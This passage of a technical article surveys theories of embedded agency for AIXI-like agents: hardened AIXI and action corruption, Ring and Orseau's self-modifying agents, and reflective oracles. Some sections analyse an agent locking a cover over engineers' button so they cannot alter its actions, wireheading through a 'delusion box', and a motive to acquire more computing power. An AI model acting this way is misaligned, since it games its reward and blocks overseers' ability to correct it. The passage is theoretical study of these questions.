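He also objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If a danger is too unusual for the trainers to notice, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will press the punishment button. Xia answers that generalising is what AIXI does best. After encountering eight deadly things that hurt more as it came closer, it should predict that the ninth will too. One critic of the essay added that a rule against damaging one's body is shorter than a list of forbidden dangers with an exception for anvils. This reply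 is convincing if the punishments closely follow real damage, but if the trainers make systematic mistakes, a rule about the trainers will predict the punishments better than a rule about damage.

Bensinger's next objection is that the punishments are small and temporary. AIXI might suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out. The earlier figures, with 100 steps left and staying put worth 50, show how much punishment it would take to prevent this. Suppose AIXI gives a probability $q$ to a reward of 1 per step at the bottom. Otherwise it expects its ordinary pay, less a total punishment of $C$. Jumping is then worth

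$$100q + (1-q)(50 - C)$$

which is less than 50 when $C$ exceeds $50q/(1-q)$. If AIXI gives the reward a probability of 1 per cent, a punishment slightly above 0.5 is enough. At 10 per cent the punishment has to exceed about 5.6, and at 50 per cent it has to exceed 50.

Bensinger suggests that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as the greatest total reward still available, which is 100 in this example. He worries that avoiding it would then dominate everything AIXI does. AIXI would need an expected punishment that large here only if it assigned a probability of about two thirds to the reward at the bottom. The trainers may have no reliable way to find out what probability it does assign. They also cannot make the punishment infinite, because AIXI would then respond to even the tiniest chance of incurring it.

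The last of Bensinger's three objections is that the better AIXI understands its trainers, the less their punishments protect it when they are absent. AIXI will notice that the trainer's hand moves towards the button just before each punishment, and correctly suspect that it won't be punished when the trainer is away. If it gets the chance, it will test this by approaching the edge alone, and nothing bad will happen.

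Pain sensors would avoid this dependence on a person, because they would work even when nobody was watching. Wyeth points out that anyone who builds an AIXI-like robot has to specify how it receives rewards, and could wire sensors in its body to lower the reward when something threatens to damage it. The robot would receive the penalty long before it knew what the signal meant, much as pain protects young children, and it would not need a definition of its body. But the sensors would only detect the kinds of harm their designers had thought of. AIXI could also discover that cutting a sensor's wire stops the penalty, so it might damage itself to escape the signal.

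Xia also proposes that AIXI's makers could frighten it with a false belief, by starting it in a simulated hell so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger doubts that this would keep AIXI afraid of the right actions. AIXI may test the belief and discover that anvils have no connection to hell, or it may be too frightened to test it and come to fear harmless actions as well.

### Small, reversible damage

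Xia's more promising idea is to let AIXI experience minor but real damage. Engineers might hold a magnet to fuse 32 and let AIXI see that its right arm slows down. They would let it act freely only after enough experiments had given it an accurate model of which changes to its hardware go with which changes in its behaviour. Some later proposals go further and have a human mentor do the dangerous exploring for the agent.

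These experiments teach AIXI something true about its machine, so the lesson does not depend on the trainer's presence. Bensinger still expects AIXI to generalise poorly to threats its programmers did not foresee. Wyeth thinks careful tampering could prepare AIXI even for the anvil, but only if its designers choose correctly on a detail that its usual definition leaves open.

He came to this through the example of brain surgery. When electrodes in people's brains change their behaviour, people can infer that their thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether AIXI could learn anything similar, and eventually discovered that they had been assuming different things about how AIXI responds to a past that includes actions it would not have chosen. Wyeth published an analysis of the two possibilities in 2024.

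The definition leaves this open because it selects the policy with the highest expected total reward, measured from the start. That policy never departs from its own choices, so its responses to histories in which it has departed from them, called off-policy histories, cannot affect its value. Wyeth and Hutter note that the policy may technically ignore the rule for optimal actions in these histories. This is harmless for an agent outside its world, but in a physical robot a loose wire could produce an off-policy history at any moment.

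Wyeth uses the term action corruption for any process that replaces an agent's chosen action with a different one. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear accident, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot in the most obvious way, it would never learn to avoid those rooms and would keep going back, each time planning to "just behave properly".

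Wyeth prefers this example to Soares's game with the thermometer. He argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls the computations on its hardware would learn how they affect the temperature around it, and that one without this control faces a somewhat unfair test. He thinks the real difficulty begins when heat or radiation makes the machine take actions that AIXI did not intend, because AIXI plans its actions rather than predicting them.

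### Two ways to treat past actions

The obvious way to extend AIXI to off-policy histories is to take the recorded actions as given. The agent updates its beliefs on the actions its body carried out and the percepts that followed, then chooses the best next action. Wyeth compares this to being handed the controller after watching a foolish friend play a video game badly. The friend's bad moves are no evidence that the controller is faulty. An AIXI of this kind treats its own past bad actions the same way, as actions that somebody happened to take, and assumes that its next command will work.

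Wyeth and Hutter's alternative ignores the recorded actions and recomputes what AIXI would have done. Wyeth now calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. At step 1 it works out what AIXI would choose with no history at all. It combines that choice with the first percept to work out the second choice, and continues in this way up to the present. In symbols,

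$$a^*_t := \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_{<t},\, e_{<t}), \qquad \pi_{\text{hard}}(a_{<t},\, e_{<t}) := a^*_t$$

where $a_{<t}$ are the actions that the body carried out before step $t$, $a^*_{<t}$ are the reconstructed choices, and $e_{<t}$ are the percepts. The recorded actions $a_{<t}$ do not appear on the right-hand side of either definition. The agent can still see what its body did if a camera shows it, because camera images are percepts.

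The two versions behave identically as long as every chosen action reaches the motors unchanged. When an action does not, hardened AIXI can compare what it would have done with what it saw happen. It treats any mismatch as a fact about the environment that its hypotheses can explain. The reconstruction does not make the agent harder to compute in principle, although an approximation takes about $t$ times as long to settle on the right answer.

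### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth's theorem describes exactly how hardened AIXI performs when something corrupts its actions. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, which responds to the actions the body actually carries out. Let $f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}, a_t, e_{<t})$ be the probability that the body carries out $a'_t$ when the agent has chosen $a_t$. This probability may depend on earlier actions and percepts, so $f$ can represent a fault that appears only in a hot room or after a fall. We write $f \circ \pi$ for the policy that results when $f$ corrupts the actions $\pi$ chooses.

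The same corruption can also be counted as part of the environment. The corrupted environment $\mu_f$ accepts the action that the agent chose, lets $f$ replace it, and passes the result to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, a_i, e_{<i})$$

The sum covers every sequence of actions the body might have carried out. In the video-game comparison, somebody in another room tampers with the controller's signal, and the player treats the tampering as another rule of the game.

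The theorem is that, for every sequence of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{hard}}}(a'_{1:t},\, e_{1:t}) = \mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a^*_{1:t})$$

On the left is the probability that hardened AIXI receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in the true environment while $f$ corrupts its actions. On the right is the probability that ordinary AIXI, with nothing interfering with its choices, receives the same percepts in $\mu_f$. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected rewards are equal too:

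$$V^{f \circ \pi_{\text{hard}}}_{\mu} = V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The proof starts with one possible sequence $a'_{1:t}$ of actions that the body carried out. The probability of this sequence together with the percepts is $\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t})$ multiplied by the probability of each corrupted action. At step $i$, hardened AIXI chooses $a^*_i$ whatever its body did earlier, so the body carries out $a'_i$ with probability $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, a^*_i, e_{<i})$. Summing over all sequences $a'_{1:t}$ gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with the choices $a^*_{1:t}$ as input. Ordinary AIXI makes the same choices in $\mu_f$ when it receives these percepts, which completes the proof.

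The argument fails for the version that trusts the recorded actions, because its choice at step $i$ depends on what its body did earlier. Different corrupted pasts lead it to different choices, so no single sequence of choices can be the input to $\mu_f$.

If $\mu$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class and $f$ is computable, then $\mu_f$ also belongs to the class. The usual guarantees about AIXI's predictions therefore hold for hardened AIXI too, even when its actions are corrupted. Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption, without ever believing that its choices depend on a brain.

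### A button that turns right into left

A small example shows how the two versions differ. A robot has learned that it receives a reward of 1 for each move to the right and 0 for each move to the left. About 1 per cent of the time, its wheels slip and it moves the wrong way. Engineers now install a button that, while they hold it down, turns every chosen "right" into "left". The robot can see when somebody is pressing the button, and its camera shows which way it moves.

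Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the button does nothing and that it turns "right" into "left". The second needs an extra rule of 20 bits, so it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. The engineers press the button four times. Each time the agent chooses right, the circuit sends "left" to the wheels, and the robot moves left.

| | Trusts the recorded actions | Hardened AIXI |
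|---|---|---|
| Action it uses to update its beliefs | left | right |
| Probability of the observed move if the button does nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the observed move if the button turns right into left | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Odds after four presses | about 1,000,000 to 1 that the button does nothing | about 92 to 1 that it turns right into left |

The version that trusts its records learns nothing about the button, because it has a record of four moves to the left, and both hypotheses predict that a robot told to move left will usually do so. More presses would only add records of the same kind. Hardened AIXI reconstructs that it chose "right" four times, and it sees four moves to the left. Each press multiplies the odds in favour of the button hypothesis by 99, so the odds are nearly even after three presses and strongly favour it after four.

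This affects what each agent does next. Suppose the engineers will hold the button down for the next 100 steps unless the robot gives up 5 units of reward to lock a cover over it. The agent that trusts its records expects about 99 units without the cover and 94 with it, so it leaves the button uncovered and receives about 1 unit. Hardened AIXI expects about 2 units without the cover and 94 with it, so it locks the cover. It gives up reward to protect the path from its choices to its wheels, although Soares said AIXI would not spend a penny on this kind of protection.

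Hardened AIXI can also compensate for damage that it cannot prevent. If the button swapped left and right, hardened AIXI would learn to choose left in order to move right. The other version would keep choosing right and moving left for as long as somebody held the button down. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth mentions such swaps as a case that hardened AIXI handles and a later design of his does not. That design is related to Self-AIXI, an agent from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

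### From the button to the anvil

Dropping an anvil on the agent would destroy it, so the engineers can only teach it about the danger by tampering with many parts of the machine in ways that they can undo. They might warm one chip, loosen a wire, hold a magnet near a second chip and briefly cut the power to a third. Hardened AIXI sees that each intervention makes its body do something other than what it chose, and it looks for the shortest explanation of all these mismatches.

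AIXI could have a separate rule for each intervention. To use invented figures, thirty rules of 20 bits each would add 600 bits to its model of the world. Or it could have one general rule that its choices reach its body through a particular circuit and that the circuit obeys ordinary physics. If AIXI already has a good model of physics, this rule might add only 250 bits. The general rule would then start with $2^{350}$ times the weight of the separate rules, and it would also predict the effects of interventions that the engineers had never tried.

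One of those predictions is that a crushed circuit delivers nothing, so under the general rule an anvil would permanently corrupt AIXI's actions. If AIXI has learned that its rewards depend on what its body does, it will expect to lose those rewards for good. A hypothesis in which its commands still get through after the circuit is gone needs an exception to the rule, which makes the hypothesis longer. Bensinger argued that a program that predicts death needs an extra rule and therefore gets little weight. With the right training, the program that needs an extra rule might instead be the one in which AIXI remains in control after the anvil falls.

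Wyeth thinks AIXI would not make the mistake of concluding from its study of the circuit that its choices never matter and that it is only watching. AIXI might conclude this because the physics of the machine produces the robot's movements whether or not anyone tampers with it. But to predict the movements of a machine that hasn't been tampered with from physics alone, a hypothesis would have to predict AIXI's choices, which is extremely hard. A hypothesis that takes those choices as inputs doesn't have to predict them.

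In Wyeth's words, the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will", meaning that it believes its choices control its body exactly when they do. If physics alone leaves AIXI unsure which of two equally likely movements will come next, for example, each step halves the weight of the hypothesis that it is a passive observer, relative to the hypothesis that its choices control its body. After 100 steps, the relative weight has fallen by a factor of $2^{100}$. When someone is tampering with the machine, the second hypothesis loses this advantage, because the choices no longer predict the movements.

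### What the theorem leaves unproved

The equality between the two agents holds for any corruption $f$, but AIXI can learn the corrupted environment only if that environment is in its hypothesis class. Simple faults such as a dead wire, a jammed arm or random noise cause no difficulty, because they are computable. Memory damage can be harder to learn. In the earlier example of the safe, the robot does whatever AIXI would do with the damaged memory. To reproduce that behaviour exactly, $f$ would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do. A rougher hypothesis, in which the arm presses the wrong keys, might still be accurate enough to keep the robot away from the magnet. AIXI also could not exactly predict a second AIXI that controlled the robot's motors, because the second AIXI's choices would be uncomputable too.

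Hardened AIXI also needs an accurate memory of its past percepts to reconstruct its choices. If damage corrupts that memory, the reconstruction will be wrong, and the agent may wrongly conclude that its body departed from its choices. Engineers could reduce this problem during training by saving a copy of the memory and restoring it after each experiment, together with a recording of what happened in the meantime. The agent could then work out what it would have done and compare this with what its body did. This would partly answer Bensinger's complaint that an agent learns little from tampering that it is made to forget, but it would not protect an agent whose memory was damaged before training was complete.

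The argument that AIXI could generalise from small experiments to the anvil is informal. Nobody has proved that the general rule about circuits would outweigh competing hypotheses, or calculated how many experiments it would take. The theorem cannot fill this gap, because the same equality holds if any other deterministic policy, even a foolish one, takes AIXI's place. It guarantees only that hardened AIXI does as well in the real world as ordinary AIXI would do in the corrupted environment. If ordinary AIXI would drop the anvil in the corrupted environment, hardened AIXI will drop it in the real world. Whether hardened AIXI damages itself therefore depends on whether ordinary AIXI would learn to recognise a trap in an environment it can represent. Wyeth's own answer relies on engineers who tamper with the machine and teach it about the outside world before they give it powerful actuators.

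A real machine could only approximate AIXI, so its past actions would be the best it could compute at the time. If it later received more computing power and recomputed what it should have done, it would often get a different answer, and it might treat its earlier mistakes as corrupted actions. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. It would then have a motive to upgrade its processor, a motive Bensinger says AIXI lacks. Wyeth could not prove that this would happen, because successive approximations may not converge in an orderly way.

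One reader of Wyeth's analysis argued that losses of computing power are much easier to model than gains. A machine can predict fairly well how a slower or damaged version of itself would behave, but it cannot work out in detail what a version ten times as capable would do, or what that version would achieve with further upgrades. At best, it could extrapolate from rough trends. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and he called it an open question whether hardened AIXI could pursue more computing power. He has since written that he no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with the problems of limited computation, although he thinks studying its approximations might still help.

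## Agents redefined as part of the world they predict

Hardened AIXI can learn to protect its hardware without believing that the hardware computes its choices. Other researchers instead redefine the agent so that it also predicts its own code, its future actions or both. Their proposals differ in how much of the agent they treat as part of the environment and in how much anyone has proved about them.

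### Programs that the environment can rewrite

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring studied an AIXI-like agent that can rewrite its own program, which the environment can read but not change. The agent is mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into something that no longer pursues its goals. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the program too. At each step, the environment returns an observation and the program $c$ that the agent will run next. A machine of unlimited speed outside the environment still runs the program.

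Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the action under consideration, and $h'$ the history one step later, after the agent has received an output $o$ that includes $c$. The agent values the action at

$$v(h,a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h') + v(h',\, c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

where $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability it gives to that output, $u(h')$ is the utility it would then receive, and $w$ is a weight that depends on how far in the future the utility arrives. The important term is $c(h')$. AIXI would have the best available action in that place. This agent has the action that the new program would choose, however bad the program is.

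Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for each parcel it sorts, sorts one parcel per step, and has 100 steps left. Dropping the anvil earns a single reward of 1 and leaves a machine that does nothing. If AIXI has no hypothesis that imitates this damage, it plans to go on sorting and values the drop at $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$, compared with 50 for leaving the anvil alone. An agent that uses the equation above and expects the anvil to leave an idle program values the drop at 1. If it wrongly expects its program to survive, it also values the drop at 50.5. The new definition lets the agent represent the damage, but the correct belief about what the anvil does still has to come from $\rho$.

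Ring and Orseau gave the agent in this model a "delusion box", a device with which it can replace its own observations and rewards. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, a behaviour known as wireheading. They then considered a simple case in which the environment can only leave the agent's program alone or replace it with a simpleton that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The original program gets the maximum reward from the box for exactly as long as it exists. An agent that knows its environment will therefore behave just like one whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged, which gives it a reason to avoid anvils.

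A survival agent, which values only its original code, can learn from damage that it recovers from. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, one action deletes the agent's program for one step, and the environment then restores it. Once the agent has enough evidence of this, it never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. This resembles Xia's plan to teach AIXI through small, reversible injuries. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most lack full proofs. The equivalence between reward-seeking and survival holds for an agent that already knows what would destroy its code, and they only expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly.

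Damage can reach an agent's memory as well as its code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, allowed the environment to alter this memory, which AIXI assumes to be perfect. They showed that in some environments such an agent can act optimally only if its behaviour is truly random.

### The agent as bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the outside machine as well. Their final model treats the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, and the agent is the string of bits on one of them. The environment reads and writes this tape like any other working memory. If $\pi_t$ is the content of the tape at step $t$, the value of everything that follows is

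$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr]$$

The equation contains no actions or percepts. The only choice is the first string $\pi_1$, which the programmers select from all strings up to a certain length to maximise $V$. After that, the laws of the environment determine what happens to the agent, including how much computation it gets.

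Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial agent is the arrangement of cells whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders.

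The best agent in this model, by definition, avoids damaging itself whenever damage would lower expected utility. But the definition does not describe such an agent or provide a way to find it. Soares objects that the programmers must also supply $\rho$, which must already contain their beliefs about the world, so the model explains little about how an agent would learn such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

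One of the paper's few definite results is that no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. The result concerns an intermediate version in which an outside machine still runs the agent's code. An environment that contains this code can give that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, used a similar model to study agents that modify themselves only after proving that the change is safe. The difficulty is finding a standard of proof that rejects obviously bad changes without blocking obviously good ones. Such a standard would govern an agent's deliberate changes to its code, but it would not teach the agent that an anvil could destroy its hardware.

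### One distribution over actions and percepts

A smaller change keeps AIXI's percepts and rewards but stops treating its actions as special. Many people had assumed this would not work. Wyeth and Hutter investigated it in 2025, after Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and found none. They called the modified agent joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ and not only the percepts, so they also give probabilities to what the agent will do. The universal distribution $\xi_U$ is a weighted sum of all such hypotheses $\nu_i$ whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. With $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$, joint AIXI predicts the next percept by

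$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

The numerator $\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)$ includes the probability of the agent's own actions, so predicting those actions well adds weight to a hypothesis and can outweigh its mistakes about percepts. Suppose hypothesis A gives every action a probability of 0.5 and predicts every percept with certainty, while hypothesis B gives the agent's actual actions a probability of 0.9 and its actual percepts 0.8. After 20 steps, ordinary AIXI has shifted the odds towards A by a factor of $(1/0.8)^{20}$, or about 87, while joint AIXI has shifted them towards B by a factor of $(0.72/0.5)^{20}$, or about 1,500.

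In effect, joint AIXI treats each action as evidence about the world. This is characteristic of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. This approach could help an agent that meets copies of itself, because its own choice is evidence about theirs.

Joint AIXI helps less with the anvil problem. A joint hypothesis can describe a robot whose actions become erratic after it passes a magnet, which no hypothesis of ordinary AIXI can do. But joint AIXI still plans as if it will take the best action at each future step, and ignores its own predictions about what it will actually do. The robot that needs to remember the combination of a safe would still plan to enter the right numbers after the magnet had erased them from its memory.

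### An environment that copies the action back

Wyeth and Hutter focused on a more basic question, whether joint AIXI learns to predict its percepts. Because the agent is harder to compute than its hypotheses, there may be no hypothesis that describes its actions correctly, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They tested the agent in nearly the simplest possible environment, where the action is 0 or 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward equals the action.

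Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever the actions are, and its predictions approach certainty. If the rule takes 10 bits to state, the mixture always gives the true sequence of rewards a probability of at least $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024. That probability is the product of the chances AIXI gave to each correct reward. AIXI can give the correct reward a chance of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, because a 66th time would push the product below 1/1024.

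The argument fails for joint AIXI because the copying rule doesn't predict actions, and a hypothesis about the whole sequence must. Ideally, the class would contain a hypothesis that uses $\xi_U$'s predictions for the actions and the copying rule for the rewards. It would predict actions as well as $\xi_U$ does and rewards perfectly, so the same argument would apply. However, $\xi_U$'s predictions are ratios of numbers that programs can approximate only from below, and in general no program can approximate such a ratio from below. The ideal hypothesis may therefore be missing from the class.

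An adversary can exploit this by using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits and copying each one into the next even position, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor then assigns the correct bit a probability that stays clearly below 1. Wyeth and Hutter took this proof from earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the true rewards shrinks to zero, even though each reward copies the action before it.

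Normalisation, a small correction to $\xi_U$, restores learning. Because $\xi_U$ is a semimeasure, its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, and normalisation divides them by their sum so that they add up to 1. If $\xi_U$ assigns probability 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, the normalised probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1 for every sequence of actions. The next percept in such an environment can be found by a finite computation, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already proved that the normalised predictor learns every computable rule of this kind.

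The positive theorem covers the adversary's sequence, so the wrong reward's share of the assigned probability must approach zero on that sequence. The failure must therefore consist of probability that $\xi_U$ leaves unassigned. Interpreting missing probability as a chance of death would imply that the unnormalised agent keeps expecting to die in a world that only returns its actions to it.

Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. The adversary's sequence must be uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one like it. The best policy in this environment is to take action 1 forever. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, the sequence would be computable and $\xi_U$ would learn it, but nobody has shown that joint AIXI would settle on it.

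The positive theorem also covers only the percepts that follow the actions taken. An agent could predict perfectly what happens while it leaves the anvil alone and still be wrong about what would happen if it dropped the anvil. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the predictions become good, whereas ordinary AIXI quickly learns to predict what follows its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether normalised predictions also succeed in environments with randomness, though they think it unlikely. None of these results is about self-damage, because the copying environment contains no hardware to damage.

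### What a reflective oracle answers

Joint AIXI's difficulties arise because the agent is harder to compute than its hypotheses. Giving the hypotheses an ordinary oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer, does not help, because the mixture of these stronger hypotheses is again harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) by using an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle.

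Each question to the oracle specifies a randomised machine, a history and a number $p$, and the oracle must say whether the machine, given that history, will output 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. For example, suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always said yes would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1, and one that always said no would be wrong because the machine would always output 1. An oracle that says yes half the time is right, because the machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, where random answers are allowed.

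The oracle also completes the probabilities of machines that may never halt. Suppose a machine outputs 0 with probability 0.5, outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so the probability of 1 ends up between 0.3 and 0.5. The completed hypotheses are ordinary probability measures, with no missing probability to represent death.

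With such an oracle, a machine can compute the mixture of all the hypotheses, so the mixture is in the hypothesis class. The agent can also use the oracle to compare its actions, choosing at random between equally good ones. Its policy then needs no more computing power than its hypotheses do, so the class includes environments that contain an exact copy of the agent. The learning problem becomes realizable, and the usual guarantees about predictions apply again.

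Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so reflective AIXI has an algorithm whose answers improve the longer it runs. No one has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm without allowing some error.

The oracle also solves the prediction problem from the copying environment. The class now includes the hypothesis that uses the predictor's own forecasts for the actions and applies the copying rule to the rewards. Kusum used this to prove that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule about selected bits, even when an adversary chooses the other bits. The result extends to rules that involve randomness. If the environment copies the action only 90 per cent of the time, the prediction approaches 90 per cent with probability 1.

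Kusum also bounds the expected number of predictions that miss by more than $\varepsilon$. If the rule and a fixed overhead together take $B$ bits, that number is at most $B \ln 2 / (2\varepsilon^2)$. For 100 bits and errors above 0.1, the bound is about 3,500. That many errors are negligible over an infinite future, but a robot might not survive the first one. The theorems are about prediction, and the bound alone does not establish whether any of the errors would involve an anvil.

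Many reflective oracles also exist, and the theory does not determine which one to use. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano linked them closely to Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If two agents receive a reward only when they turn the same way, one oracle can lead both to turn left and another can lead both right. Wyeth suggests choosing a specially cooperative oracle for games between copies, but he has not yet studied this.

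The oracle gives the agent the exact self-model that AIXI lacks, but it does not determine how the agent plans. An agent with that model could still plan as though nothing could change its policy.

### Agents that are unsure what they will do

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, does change how the agent plans. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it predicts its own later actions and takes the action with the highest expected total reward given those predictions. It optimises only the present action, so its design doesn't make it certain that it will carry out a plan.

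Wyeth describes the design as a theoretical model of policy distillation, in which an agent learns to imitate the results of its own planning. He does not think it makes much sense as a theory of embedded agency, because it keeps beliefs about the policy separate from beliefs about the environment. The convergence analysis assumed that the agent's own policy was among the policies it considered, but did not give an example where this holds. Wyeth and three co-authors have since used reflective oracles to construct one. He wrote in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth* that the result suggests an embedded version of AIXI.

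A second assumption, "reasonable off-policy", is more problematic. Wyeth explains it with an example he credits to a colleague. An agent on an island could swim to a better island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 50, arriving is worth 80 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to swim and jumps in. An agent that gives itself a probability $p$ of swimming values the jump at $80p$, and stays unless $p$ exceeds 62.5 per cent. If it never jumps, it never finds out that it would have swum. Under the assumption, the agent in effect knows in advance that it would swim.

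This self-doubt could also protect the agent from the anvil. If the water would short-circuit the robot's motors, AIXI could sink because it is confident that it will follow its plan, while an agent that predicts its own later actions could foresee that it would sink. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off between trusting oneself to follow a plan and being able to reason about damage that would disrupt it.

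His own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines the joint distribution with a reflective oracle and plans one step ahead. Let $\xi^O$ be the universal distribution over actions and percepts that a reflective oracle $O$ makes available. The agent chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi^O}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\,a\Bigr]$$

and leaves its later actions to the prediction. If $\xi^O$ predicts that the parcel-sorting robot will do nothing after the anvil falls, the robot values the drop at 1, as in Ring and Orseau's model.

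With a reflective oracle, a joint distribution and two separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor, so choosing one over the other only introduces an initial bias that evidence can correct. In Wyeth's view, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. The agent also avoids one of the problems that Demski and Garrabrant described, because $\xi^O$ gives every finite history a nonzero probability. An agent that has read its own source code can therefore still calculate what would follow from an action it is almost certain not to take. Wyeth leaves open how good such calculations are when the probability is tiny.

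Wyeth's results on action corruption come closest to a theorem about self-damage. If the environment, the policy and the process that corrupts the actions are all computable with the oracle, the agent's predictions become accurate for the actions its body carries out. To show that the agent also learns the values of its other actions, Wyeth assumes that the body has at least a fixed positive chance of carrying out any action at any step. Under this assumption, the agent will eventually drop an anvil on itself if one stays within reach. If the chance of dropping it is one in a thousand per step, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 steps.

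Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent nearly certain to keep using this decision rule will act almost as well as the best possible policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not normally take. He thinks cooperative oracles might repair the proof but does not believe the theorem is true as stated.

### Learning from agents like oneself

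The most extensive of these theories is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a Google team published with Hutter in November 2025. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its environment. The team uses reflective oracles to ensure that the hypothesis class contains the true universe, and also offers an alternative construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor. In a discussion of the paper, Wyeth placed this alternative halfway between his own distribution and logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He and the team had independently arrived at the idea of a joint distribution whose hypothesis class contains the truth.

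The theory adds a way for an agent to use what it knows about itself to learn about other agents, and vice versa. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents share part of their description. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore favours universes in which similar agents behave similarly. The team proves that such a prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

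Its main application is cooperation. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of the other's. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it can cooperate. The team also proves that its agents end up close to an equilibrium in which each plays its best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself.

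In Bensinger's example, an AIXI machine that saw an anvil crush its twin could not infer that an anvil would stop its own actions too. An agent that expects similar machines to behave similarly might make that prediction. This would apply the theory to hardware, however, whereas its theorems about behaviour concern games and do not establish how much weight the agent would give to the prediction.

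### Unlimited computation

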